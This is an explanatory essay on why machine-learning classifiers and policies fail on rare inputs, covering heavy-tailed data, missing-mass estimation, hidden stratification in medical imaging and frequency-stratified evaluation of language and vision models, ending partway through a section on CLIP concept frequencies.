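# Why Learned Systems Fail on Rare Inputs, and What That Means for Deploying Them

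## What rare inputs are and why they can carry most of the risk

A rare input, or low-frequency input, is one of a kind that makes up a very small share of a machine-learning system's training data or of the data it receives in use. For a self-driving car, a motorcyclist lying on the road is a rare input. Learned systems usually do worst on rare inputs. In some uses, errors on these inputs also do the most damage, so a system can have an excellent average score and still be dangerous.

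Two kinds of learned system matter here, classifiers and policies. A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a photograph to "bird", or a heart trace to "atrial fibrillation" or "no atrial fibrillation". A policy chooses actions in sequence, and each action affects the inputs that come next; software that steers a car is a policy. Engineers build both from a training set, a collection of examples (for a classifier, usually inputs paired with the correct labels). A loss function gives each output a number that is larger the worse the output is, and training adjusts the system's parameters, its internal numbers, in small steps that reduce the average loss over the training set. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, describe both kinds of system with a single formula, an average over the data of some objective (a loss for a classifier,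 a reward for a policy), and much of the trouble with rare inputs comes from that average.

### Heavy tails and subpopulations

In real data, a few kinds of thing are very common, and these form the head of the distribution. The many rare kinds form the tail. Under Zipf's law, the i-th most frequent kind has a frequency proportional to i to the power of minus β, with β near or above 1. Words are the standard example. In the Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English, "the" accounts for nearly 7% of all words and "of" for a little over 3.5%, but after the few dozen most common words, the frequencies become tiny.

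How much the tail adds up to depends on β. Take 50,000 kinds of input with β equal to 1. The most frequent kind makes up almost 9% of inputs, and the least frequent fewer than two in a million. The top 100 kinds together still cover only about 46% of inputs, so the other 49,900 cover more than half. With β equal to 2, the top 100 would cover over 99%. Heavy-tailed data, in the sense that matters here, are data like those with β equal to 1, where the infrequent kinds together make up a substantial share of all inputs. (Probability theorists have a different, technical definition, about how fast the chance of extreme values shrinks.)

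A "kind" of input is harder to define than the word examples suggest. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, groups of similar inputs that each have their own frequency. The class "bird" contains many species, photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. Feldman cites the SUN image benchmark, where extra human annotations revealed a long tail within single classes. A few patterns of visibility account for most pictures of buses, and a great many others are rare. He adds that a subpopulation need not match any category a person could name, since it depends on how the learning algorithm represents its inputs, so nobody can simply list the rare kinds in advance.

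A rare kind of input can also consist entirely of ordinary parts. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman draws on some 30 years of work on self-driving cars and gives the example of a stop sign on a pole with a person's hand on it. If the pole stands in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross, and go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay put until the worker flips the sign to "slow". Any reasonable training set has plenty of pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but it may have very few examples of that combination.

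Feldman also assumes that an algorithm may be unable to predict well on a subpopulation until the training set has at least one example from it. One example may not be enough. A learner's sample efficiency is how few examples it needs to reach a given performance. If a learner needs 100 examples of a kind that makes up one input in 100,000, the training set has to contain around 10 million inputs.

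### Three situations that people call rarity

An input can be equally rare in training and in use. For example, a hospital's archive of scans might show some tumour once in 20,000 patients, and its future patients might have that tumour at the same rate. A classifier trained on the archive can still fail on the tumour, even though nothing has changed between training and use. The archive may hold fewer cases than the learning method needs, in which case a larger archive with the same proportions would help.

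More data will not always help, though. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on a mixture of 32 artificial prediction tasks whose frequencies fell off as a power law. The networks could learn each task alone, but all the tasks had to share one internal layer of limited width. The loss over the mixture is the sum of each task's loss multiplied by that task's frequency. From this they prove that the best network of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility, which is the frequency of a task times the amount of that task's error that the feature removes. Features for rare tasks tend to rank last, so a narrow network leaves them out even with unlimited data. In the experiments, the loss stopped improving within 100,000 training steps, and training for up to ten times longer did not lower it further.

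That proof covers a simple linear set-up, but Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern in language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They inserted new tasks into the training text at controlled frequencies, and only the larger models learned the tasks that were both infrequent and complex. They distinguish this limit from poor sample efficiency, which more data would fix.

An input can also be absent from the training set. The engineers may never have collected data in the right conditions, such as on frozen roads or during floods, or the event may have been too rare to turn up even in well-collected data. Koopman compares the second case to recording the results of a million Powerball tickets. The record will almost certainly lack a grand prize, the outcome people dream about, because the odds of winning one are 1 in 292,201,338. Statisticians cannot list what is missing, but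 they can estimate the missing mass, which is the probability that the next input is of a kind absent from the data set.

Some inputs are rare in training but common in use, which is an instance of distribution shift. A team that collects driving data almost entirely on sunny days makes rain a rare input for its system, even if the cars end up in a rainy city. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because it hadn't been trained in rain or in construction zones, where yellow vests are common.

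Koopman calls all of these edge cases, a term he applies to anything that the training data under-represent or lack. That is a good answer to a company that excuses an incident by calling the situation unusual, since whether the public finds a situation unusual has no bearing on whether the car can handle it. But the term is too broad for diagnosis. He holds that, equipment defects aside, any mistake by a self-driving car is an edge case by definition, so calling a mistake an edge case does not identify its cause. Distinguishing the causes matters in practice because the checks for them differ. An engineer can detect distribution shift by comparing the training data with logs from use, but the same comparison would find nothing wrong in the case of the tumour in the hospital archive.

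### Average loss against risk

If scenario i makes up a share pᵢ of the training data and the system's average loss on it is ℓᵢ, then training minimises

L = p₁ℓ₁ + p₂ℓ₂ + p₃ℓ₃ + …

A scenario here is a nameable type of situation with many possible variations. Take Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, an essay from the driving-technology company Mobileye. Their example is a fallen motorcycle rider lying in the road and facing oncoming traffic. If the scenario has frequency p and the loss on a single input cannot exceed some maximum M, the scenario contributes at most p times M to the average, even if the system fails on it every time. (Some loss functions have no maximum, and a confident mistake can then weigh a good deal more, but p still multiplies it.)

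Suppose p is one in a million. Eliminating the failure then lowers the average loss by at most a millionth of M. Training could lower the average just as much by reducing the loss by a hundred-thousandth of M on a common scenario that makes up a tenth of the data. But the failure recurs across most variations of the scene, so the next fallen rider is in as much danger as the last one, even though the average time between failures may look acceptable.

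Risk is a different quantity. The EU's AI Act, in the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, treats risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), from the US standards institute's framework for managing AI risk, likewise combines the probability of an event with the magnitude of its consequences. Neither definition prescribes a formula. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply, which gives the expected harm:

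risk = sum over scenarios of (frequency in use × failure rate × harm per failure)

Multiplying the number of errors by the harm of each makes one error with a harm of 100 as bad as a hundred errors with a harm of 1. People who worry especially about catastrophes would give the single large error more weight, which would strengthen the case for attending to rare inputs.

The risk formula weights each error by the harm it causes, which the training objective does not, and it uses the frequencies of inputs in deployment rather than in the training set. An ordinary loss function assigns the same penalty to mistaking a plastic bag for a rock as to mistaking a person for a plastic bag, unless an engineer weights the two errors differently.

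The following invented figures show how much the two quantities can differ. A system receives a million inputs, of which 999,000 are routine and 1,000 are rare.

| | Inputs | Error rate | Errors | Harm per error | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 999,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 10 | 1 | about 10 |
| Rare | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 100 | 5,000 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 0.006% | about 60 | | about 5,010 |

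The system makes about 60 errors and is right 99.994% of the time. About 5,000 of the 5,010 units of harm, or 99.8%, come from the rare inputs, which make up one in a thousand of all inputs.

Suppose the engineers release a new version that makes no errors on routine inputs, but its error rate on rare inputs rises from 5% to 5.5%. The new version makes 55 errors instead of 60, so it is more accurate, but the harm increases from 5,010 to 5,500. A team that chose between the two versions by accuracy would pick the more harmful one.

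Only data can show whether real systems look like this. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assert that the tail as a whole accounts for most of the safety risk of driving, but they offer no breakdown of harm by scenario, and their essay promotes a Mobileye tool for finding rare failures. The claim is still plausible for driving. Liu and Feng put the rate for human drivers at about one fatal crash per hundred million miles, so nearly all driving data contain little information about the outcome people most want to avoid. They see the same difficulty in medical diagnosis and in collision-avoidance systems for aircraft.

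### The accuracy paradox

People argued publicly about the weakness of average scores long before machine learning. In 1884 Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published results from an experiment in forecasting tornadoes for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools the results. Of 2,803 forecasts, 28 correctly predicted a tornado and 2,680 correctly predicted none, so 96.6% were correct. Finley missed 23 tornadoes and raised 72 false alarms.

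Two months later G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who wrote "no tornado" every time, without looking at a weather map, would have been right on 2,752 occasions, or 98.2%. This forecaster would have caught none of the 51 tornadoes, while Finley had caught 28. Gilbert said the fallacy was to treat forecasting a very rare event and forecasting its absence as equally difficult. The problem is known as the accuracy paradox, in which a useless classifier can have a higher accuracy than a useful one when one class is rare. In November of the same year the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a score equal to the share of tornadoes caught minus the share of quiet occasions with a false alarm. Finley would score about 0.52, and the forecaster who always wrote "no tornado" would score zero. Peirce also gave an expression for the average profit per prediction, an early attempt to judge forecasts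 by their value.

The paradox still appears in medical work. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* compares two versions of a model that screens patients for opioid misuse. The version with 86.7% accuracy missed 139 of the 226 people in the test set with a history of misuse. After the researchers moved its decision threshold, accuracy fell to 83.6%, but the model missed 110 people instead of 139, so the less accurate version is better for screening.

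In both cases the rare class had a label, so a table of counts was enough to expose the problem. Failures on a subpopulation within a class are harder to detect. If a pedestrian detector fails on people whose legs are behind a car bonnet, those failures are counted under "pedestrian" along with thousands of easy successes, and the share of pedestrians found can look excellent too.

### When the average is a fair guide

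Rare inputs carry more risk than routine ones only when the rare-to-routine ratios of frequency, error rate and harm per error multiply to more than 1. In the worked example, these ratios are about 1/1,000, 5,000 and 100, so the rare inputs carry about 500 times as much risk as the routine ones.

If every error does the same harm, total harm depends only on the number of errors. Accuracy then tracks risk exactly, provided the test inputs have the same mix as the inputs in use, although 50 of the 60 errors would still fall on rare inputs. Spelling suggestions on a telephone are close to this case, since a bad suggestion causes a moment's annoyance whichever word it concerns. If the tail is also thin, with perhaps 10 rare inputs in the million, the rare inputs account for half an error out of about ten and a half, so a team that works on average performance is addressing nearly all of the risk.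 But a thin tail can still carry most of the risk if harm is unequal. At 100 units per error on rare inputs, those 10 inputs would produce 50 units of expected harm, against 10 from all the rest.

The worked example was easy because the frequencies, error rates and harms were given. For a real system, someone has to find them. The first step is to measure how much of the world the data set leaves out, and the second is to test how performance changes with frequency instead of relying on a single score. Where performance drops, the next step is to diagnose the cause, because a shortage of examples, a model that is too small and a mismatch with the conditions of use need different remedies. The step after the remedy is to estimate how often the remaining rare failures will occur, which is hard because they are rare. Nobody can decide whether to deploy the system, or within what limits, until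 this work is done. Companies and regulators have already had to make that decision after incidents with robotaxis.

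## Measuring how much of the world a data set leaves out

An engineer can use a data set alone to estimate how much it leaves out. They choose the unit to count, rank the kinds by how often each occurs, estimate the Zipf exponent β, and count the singletons (the kinds that occur exactly once). They then use the singleton count to estimate the missing mass, which is the probability that a new input is of a kind not in the data set. Choosing the unit is harder than the arithmetic, and every later number depends on that choice.

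### Choosing the unit

The cheapest unit is the class, because the labels already exist. Gupta, Dollár and Girshick, in *LVIS*, planned a collection of 2.2 million outlined objects in 164,000 images. It would cover over 1,000 categories, and they expected many of these to have few examples, since categories in natural images follow Zipf's law. Finer units are the subpopulation, the scenario and the concept, meaning a named thing or property such as "wet road". (One input can contain several concepts.)

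Suppose 10,000 photographs all carry the label "bird". The missing mass estimated by the method explained below depends on what we count. It would be zero if we count classes, because there are no singletons, 3% if we count species and find 300 singletons, and 100% if we count exact images, because every photograph is a singleton. A sensible unit groups examples similar enough that a system trained on some of them will usually handle the rest, but nobody can be sure of that before testing the system.

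### Ranking the counts

The next step is to sort the kinds from most to least frequent and plot the logarithm of each count against the logarithm of its rank. Under Zipf's law, the points lie near a straight line with slope −β. The obvious ways to estimate β are to fit a line to the points or to use a standard maximum-likelihood formula, which gives the exponent that makes the observed counts most probable.

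Both methods treat the observed ranks as the true ones. Pilgrim and Hills (2020) show in *Bias in Zipf's Law Estimators* that the usual maximum-likelihood estimate is too high when the true exponent is below about 1.5. The most frequently observed kind isn't necessarily the most probable, and many kinds in the tail are never observed, so those that are observed get ranked too high. For six kinds with counts of 10, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, a standard estimator gives an exponent of 1.27, while a calculation that allows for every possible true ranking gives 1.16. Because a higher β means a thinner tail, this bias makes the data set seem to leave out less than it does.

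The exact calculation is too slow for real data sets. Pilgrim and Hills simulate data from many candidate exponents, rank each simulated data set just as they ranked the real one, and keep the exponents that give the closest match. This method removed most of the bias on artificial data, but two versions of it disagreed on books, because language is more complicated than independent draws from a power law. An estimate of β is therefore best treated as a rough description of the tail. The missing mass can be estimated without β.

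### The chance that a kind is absent

Suppose a kind has frequency p, and the data set consists of n independent draws. Each draw misses the kind with probability 1 − p, so all n draws miss it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

For small p, the chance that a data set of n inputs contains no example of a kind with frequency p is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, where np is the expected number of occurrences. If p = 1/n, the expected number is one, and the chance that the kind is absent is about e⁻¹, or 37%. With three expected occurrences the chance is still 5%, and with one tenth of an expected occurrence it is 90%. So a data set of a million inputs will lack more than a third of the kinds with a frequency of one in a million.

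### Good–Turing estimation

Nobody knows the frequencies of the unseen kinds, so adding up their probabilities directly is impossible. Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way around this at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, as *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) recounts. The Good–Turing estimate is

missing mass ≈ number of singletons / n

The estimate can be justified by leaving out each input in turn and checking whether its kind appears among the other n − 1. The kind is missing only if it is a singleton, in which case the input would have been new to someone who had collected only the others. The share of inputs that would have been new is therefore the number of singletons divided by n.

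Algebra also shows that the number of singletons divided by n is, on average, close to the missing mass. The expected missing mass after n draws is the sum over all kinds of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, the probability of each kind times the chance that it is absent. Kind i is a singleton with probability npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, because any one of the n draws can hit it and the rest must miss. Dividing by n and summing over all kinds gives the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which differs from the expected missing mass only by a factor of 1 − pᵢ in each term. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, cite an earlier proof that the average error from this difference is at most 1/n.

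Feldman illustrates his theorem on memorisation with 50,000 samples drawn from 50,000 kinds under Zipf's law with β equal to 1. He gives the expected share of singletons as about 17% of the samples, or about 8,500, so about 17% of new inputs will be of kinds that the data set lacks. Only about 12,700 kinds appear in the data set, so about 37,300 kinds, three quarters of the total, are missing.

The missing mass falls slowly as the sample grows. Doubling the sample to 100,000 would lower it only to about 12%, and reducing it to 1% would take roughly 800,000 samples, 16 times the original number. A related formula, the Good–Toulmin estimate, predicts how many new kinds another batch will contain. For a batch as large as the first, the estimate is the number of kinds seen once, minus the number seen twice, plus the number seen three times, and so on. Here it predicts about 7,000 new kinds in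 the second 50,000 samples. The estimate becomes unstable for batches larger than the original sample.

### How far to trust the estimate

The Good–Turing estimate is accurate in absolute terms when there are many independent samples. Its typical error in the worked example is about 0.2 percentage points, according to a formula from Rajaraman and colleagues.

The estimate is less reliable for small samples. In *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) asked a language model one question 15 times and sorted the answers by meaning. Three meanings occurred only once, so the estimate is 3/15, or 20%. This is close to the true value, which they had set at 21% for the example, but one singleton more or less would have moved the estimate by almost 7 points. The same error formula, which is only approximate for so few draws, gives a typical error of about 17 points.

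Even with a large sample, an estimate of the missing mass can have a small absolute error but a large relative one. Suppose one input in 100,000 is of a dangerous kind and all other inputs are of one common kind. A sample of 50,000 will lack the dangerous kind about 61% of the time, and the estimate will then be zero. The error is one in 100,000, but a fleet of cars that receives a million inputs a day would meet the dangerous kind about ten times daily. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that no estimator of the missing mass is reliable in relative terms for every possible source.

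The draws also have to be independent, which consecutive frames of video are not. If a car's camera records ten frames of everything it passes, no kind occurs exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate is zero however much the data set lacks. Nakul, Muthukumar and Pananjady (2026), in *Next-token functional estimation*, simulated a source that tends to repeat itself and found that the estimate's error stayed about the same as the sample grew. Their correction removes each observation along with the next few, then checks whether its kind appears in what remains. How many to remove depends on how long past observations continue to affect later ones. A cruder fix is to count encounters instead of frames, provided that separate encounters are close to independent.

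The estimate also assumes a fixed source, so it does not hold under distribution shift. It also fails if someone has deleted every category with fewer than ten examples, because no singletons remain and the estimate is zero however much the data set leaves out. Singletons therefore have to be counted in the raw collection, before any curation.

The estimate is also a total over all unseen kinds, so it doesn't give the probability of any particular one. But a team that cares about unseen kinds involving pedestrians can estimate their total probability by counting only the singletons that involve pedestrians and dividing by n. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026) proves that the missing mass with a given property can be estimated as efficiently as the whole missing mass, as long as the property is fixed in advance.

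### Rarity inside a class

In *Capturing long-tail distributions of object subcategories*, Zhu, Anguelov and Ramanan (2014) looked for rare cases within the classes of PASCAL, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Annotators had marked which landmark points of each object were visible, and Zhu and colleagues counted how often each visibility pattern occurred. They found a long tail of rare patterns for both people and buses, and their plots extend to about 1,000 patterns for people and about 60 for buses. People usually stand upright, but they can also crouch, ride horses or be hidden behind furniture. A count by class would group all these cases into one very frequent category.

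In medicine, the same problem is called hidden stratification. A class contains unrecognised subsets, and a model does badly on some of them. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays. The model found 98.1% of the 643 fractures in the test data. A radiologist then labelled the fractures by location and appearance, which showed that the model had found 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures (those in the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. By these figures, cervical fractures were 13% of all the fractures but about 7 of the 12 that the model missed.

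In a second case, involving collapsed lungs, the model had an AUC of 0.87, meaning that it gave a random film with the condition a higher score than a random film without it 87% of the time. But 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had a chest drain, which is the usual treatment. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for untreated patients, who are the ones in danger.

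The drain also gave the model a shortcut, so rarity was not the only cause here. In a third data set, of limb X-rays, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a small subset was easier for the model than a large one. Films with metal hardware made up 11% of abnormal cases and had an AUC of 0.98, while those with degenerative joint disease made up 43% and had an AUC of 0.76. A low count is a reason to check a subset, but only testing can show whether the model fails on it.

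"Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging" tests three ways of finding hidden subsets. Experts can list the subsets in advance and label the test data to match, which is thorough but limited to the subsets they think of. An auditor can look for a pattern in the model's errors, which is how the missing drains were noticed, but may overlook a subset with only a handful of cases. Or an algorithm can group the images by how the model represents them internally and flag the groups with high error rates. This worked well on the lung films, where 17% of the images in the high-error group had drains, against 84% in the low-error group, but it separated almost nothing on the limb films.

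Teams often skip all three and divide the data by whatever the records contain, such as age, sex or hospital. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that clinically important failures do not always correspond to these categories.

### Scoring rareness without subgroup labels

In *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (2022), Jiang, Najibi and colleagues at the robotaxi company Waymo replaced the count of kinds with a continuous rarity score. They were working on a detector, software that locates vehicles from laser scans. They considered an object rare if few other objects lay near it in feature space, where each object is a point whose coordinates are numbers the detector computes internally.

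They first trained a detector on the 10% of the data for which they allowed themselves labels, and ran it on the rest. For each detected object they extracted the feature vector x and compressed it. They then trained a normalizing flow, a learned and reversible function that maps feature vectors to points z from a bell-shaped distribution. Because the function is reversible, the density at x follows from a standard formula:

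log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(dz/dx)|

The last term corrects for how much the function stretches or squeezes the space around x. The rareness score is −log p(x), so objects in sparse regions score high. People labelled the highest-scoring objects, about 3% of the remaining tracks (a track is one object followed over time), and software labelled the others. The team then retrained the detector.

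Checking the result required a group known to be rare, so the test used vehicles over 7 metres long. Average precision measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how completely and correctly a detector finds them. The best version of the method scored 0.571, a relative gain of 30.97% over the 0.436 scored by a detector with human labels for the same 13% of the data. A detector with human labels for all the data scored 0.602.

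Jiang and colleagues also separate rare objects from difficult ones. A distant car behind a hedge may return only a few laser points, and training on thousands more such cars would not supply the missing points. But an oddly shaped trailer in plain view may be easy to recognise once the detector has been trained on enough examples. Standard methods for choosing what to label don't distinguish between the two, because the detector has low confidence in both cases.

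The team tested this with five detectors that differed only in their random starting points. Labelling the objects on which the five disagreed most gave an average precision of 0.353 on large vehicles, no better than the 0.355 from labelling objects at random. When the team first discarded objects that were more than 50 metres away or had 200 laser points or fewer, selecting by disagreement gave 0.478. Choosing objects that the detector got wrong gave only 0.341. This is good evidence that a team should filter out hopeless cases such as these before paying for labels or mining failures automatically.

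The evidence that the method finds unknown kinds of rarity is weaker, since anyone could have listed length as a property. Some of the "rarest" objects turned out to be labelling mistakes. The method also gives no score to objects that the detector misses, and the features it uses can lack the relevant difference. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages networks to ignore "nuisance" variation, such as how a scanner acquired an image, even though this variation can cause the errors. The scores also cannot be added up to give a missing mass, because they only rank objects and their size depends on how the features are scaled.

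### Rare combinations of common factors

All these methods require someone to choose categories or features, and there is no agreed way to choose them. Zhu and colleagues say that the right criterion for grouping images is unknown, and that common clustering algorithms tend to produce groups of similar size, which would hide a long tail.

Combinations are the hardest part to measure. Suppose a driving scene has six independent factors, such as weather, road type and the nearest road user, and each factor has ten equally common values. In 50,000 scenes every value appears about 5,000 times, so counting any single factor gives no singletons and a missing mass of practically zero. But there are a million possible combinations, and each has about a 95% chance of being absent from the data set, so about 95% of new scenes will be combinations it lacks. Koopman's example of a stop sign in a construction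 worker's hand is one such combination.

Real data are less extreme, but the effect is still strong. *Forking* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) took pairs of adjacent tokens (words or pieces of words) from a training text and measured how often, in new text, the next token was one that had never followed that pair in training. This share fell only slowly as pairs became more common. By the paper's fit, the share for a pair seen 1,000 times was still about a fifth of the share for a pair seen once.

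Dividing inputs into finer kinds never lowers the true missing mass, because an input whose coarse kind is absent from the data also belongs to an absent finer kind. A team can therefore treat an estimate by class as a rough lower bound, and repeat the count for scenarios and for pairs of factors that it suspects interact. Counting every combination of factors would not help, because nearly every input would then count as new, even though the system may handle most new combinations well.

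## Testing how performance falls with frequency

Unlike the missing mass, frequency-stratified evaluation measures how well a system does on inputs of an unseen kind, or of a kind that occurs only twice in the data. To run it, a team can count how often each test item's kind occurs in the training data, sort the items into bins by that count, and score each bin separately.

### From bins to a single score

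Counts can run from one to many millions, so each bin is usually wider than the last by a constant factor. The following invented results are for a classifier tested on 10,000 items drawn at random from the inputs it receives in use.

| Training examples of the same kind | Test items | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | 9,000 | 97% | 96.6% to 97.3% |
| 100 to 999 | 800 | 92% | 90% to 94% |
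| 10 to 99 | 180 | 80% | 74% to 85% |
| 1 to 9 | 20 | 60% | 39% to 78% |

The average accuracy over all items is 96.2%, and it would fall only to 96.1% if the system failed on every item in the rarest bin. A balanced score, which weights each group equally, is 82% with these bins as the groups. When the groups are classes, this score is called class-balanced accuracy. The worst-group score is the lowest accuracy in any group, here 60%.

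The average score suits a system whose errors all do similar harm. Class-balanced accuracy makes sense when rare classes matter as much as common ones, as in a survey of bird species. A system that has to work for every group of patients needs a worst-group score. None of these scores weights errors by harm, so a team concerned with safety should also put each bin's error rate into the risk formula.

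Balanced and worst-group scores also depend on where the team draws the boundaries. If the team split the rarest bin in half and each half scored 60%, the balanced score would fall from 82% to 78% with no change in the system.

### How many test items a bin needs

Suppose a system gets 18 of 20 rare items right, or 90%. The Wilson interval is a standard 95% range for a proportion p measured on n items:

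[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For an observed accuracy of p = 0.9 on n = 20 inputs, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 70% to 97%. The test therefore can't distinguish a system that fails on 3% of these inputs from one that fails on 30%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives an upper limit of 103% here.

A gain of 5 or 10 percentage points on so few items could easily be noise. Say an old version got 16 of the same 20 items right, and the two versions differ on only two items. If the versions were equally good, both differences would still favour the same version half the time. To pass the usual 5% significance threshold, the new version would have to beat the old one on at least six items and lose on none, a gain of 30 points.

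Worst-group scores are also usually too low, because each is the lowest of many noisy scores. Suppose a system's true accuracy is 90% on each of 20 groups, and each group has 20 test items. The lowest observed score will be 75% or less about 59% of the time.

With 400 items, the interval around a score of 90% narrows to between 87% and 93%. But for a kind of input that makes up one in 100,000, a team would need about 40 million random inputs to find 400 examples. Testers therefore collect or write rare items deliberately, or they pool many rare kinds in one bin. Pooling gives a precise score for the bin but not for any single kind in it.

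### Rare facts

Much of the early evidence on language models comes from trivia questions. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents relevant to each question. For a question about the city where Dante was born, a document was relevant if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. Counting mentions of just Dante or just Florence was not enough, because those counts no longer correlated with accuracy among questions with fewer than five relevant documents.

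The joint count is also rough. When the team read one relevant document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some of what was needed.

The largest model in the study, BLOOM with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents, and over 55% when there were around 10,000. Kandpal and colleagues left out bins with fewer than 500 questions, which was sensible given the intervals above.

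*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) used a measure that is easier to obtain, the monthly page views of the Wikipedia article on a question's subject. Page views reflect what people look up, so they are only a proxy for what a model's training data contain. The researchers generated about 14,000 questions of 16 types from a public database. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and the strongest version of GPT-3 scored 19%. Each score has a margin of error of about one percentage point, so GPT-3's small lead is probably real. Larger models improved mainly on popular subjects.

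Kandpal and colleagues were somewhat more positive about larger models. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Extending that trend, they estimated that a BLOOM model would need over 10¹⁸ parameters to match people. That is millions of times larger than any model they tested, so the estimate is more useful as evidence of how slowly accuracy rose with size than as a forecast. The models in both studies date from 2022 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how accurate current systems are.

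Mallen and colleagues also found that some questions are easy to guess. Accuracy was high on questions about which country something is in and had no trend with popularity, apparently because names give clues. For questions about a film's director, accuracy rose clearly with popularity. A bin can therefore score well because it contains many guessable questions, so comparing bins within one type of question is safer.

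### Rare words

*LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's own training text to build a test for rare words. The models came from the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train language models on only 10 million or 100 million words. BLiMP, one of the challenge's existing tests, measures whether a model can identify which of two sentences is grammatical, but it mostly uses common words. The tested words in its 2,000 sentence pairs on reflexive pronouns and similar agreements all occur at least 512 times in the larger BabyLM corpus.

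Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger language model, writes example sentences for each selected noun or verb. Software then pairs the sentences and swaps the target words. For example, sentences about a cat sleeping on a mat and a boat sailing on the sea become sentences about a boat sleeping on a mat and a cat sailing on the sea. The model under test should assign the original sentences a higher probability than the swapped ones, and guessing would score 50%.

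This task, WordSwap, tests meaning. InflectionSwap exchanges forms of the same word, as in "He couldn't sleeping last night", and AgreementSwap tests grammatical agreement, as in "The strategists analyzes". The bins range from words that occur once to words that occur at least 512 times, and the two grammar tasks have an extra bin for forms that never occur. Algayres and colleagues excluded words that were rare only in one form, such as a rare plural of a common noun.

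A model might fail on a rare word because the training text had too little information to infer its meaning. To exclude such cases from WordSwap, the team took a training sentence containing the word, replaced the word with the invented "blick", and asked Llama which of two new sentences used "blick" correctly. They kept an item only if Llama answered all four versions of this question correctly. This shows that the text had enough information for a model that had already learned a great deal of English, but a small model still learning the surrounding words may need more.

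The team tested eight model designs, each trained once on each corpus. The accuracy drop below is the average fall from the most frequent bin to the rarest bin. The spread ratio is the gap between the best and worst models in the rarest bin, divided by the same gap in the most frequent bin.

| | Drop, 10M words | Drop, 100M words | Spread ratio, 10M | Spread ratio, 100M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordSwap | 31.9 points | 29.1 points | 1.44 | 3.80 |
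| InflectionSwap | 19.9 | 17.5 | 1.80 | 2.38 |
| AgreementSwap | 12.6 | 7.9 | 0.90 | 1.26 |
| All tasks | 20.8 | 16.3 | 1.29 | 2.11 |

A ratio of 3.80 means the models differed nearly four times as much on the rarest words as on the most common ones, so a buyer who compared them on common words would miss most of the difference. The overall score, which gives every bin equal weight, ranged from about 70% to 89% on each corpus.

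These differences are large enough to trust, because the standard error of the LongTail-Swap scores is below 2 points in every bin. For BLiMP sorted into the same bins, the standard error reaches 20 points, so a 95% interval extends roughly 40 points on either side of the score.

The frequency effect is weaker for grammar. On the larger corpus, AgreementSwap scores had no reliable correlation with frequency. Algayres and colleagues suggest that a model can recognise a plural from its final "-s" without knowing the noun, and a second experiment supports this. They trained one model design on whole words, parts of words or single characters. On the smaller corpus, the overall LongTail-Swap score was 72% with whole words and 82% with characters, and the gain came from the grammar tasks.

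How often a word appeared in the training text did not fully determine how well models handled it. Models trained on 100 million words did better on rare words than models trained on 10 million, even when the words appeared the same number of times in both corpora and so made up a tenth as large a share of the larger one. The extra text presumably helped the models interpret the few sentences containing the rare word. But the whole-word model did no better than chance on the meaning of words that occurred once in the larger corpus, although it stayed above chance on such words in the smaller one. The team suspects that a model of fixed size loses what it learned from a single example when it has much more text to fit. All the models in the main comparison had roughly 125 million parameters, so it is unclear how either effect changes with model size.

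### Rare concepts in pictures

CLIP models learn from captioned pictures to score how well a text fits an image. They can classify pictures "zero-shot", by comparing each one with the names of the classes, without labelled examples for the task. The term suggests that the classes were absent from the training data. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) checked this in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* by counting how often each of 4,029 concepts appeared in five training sets of 3 million to 400 million image-caption pairs. They counted a pair only if the concept appeared in the caption and an image-tagging model also detected it in the picture.

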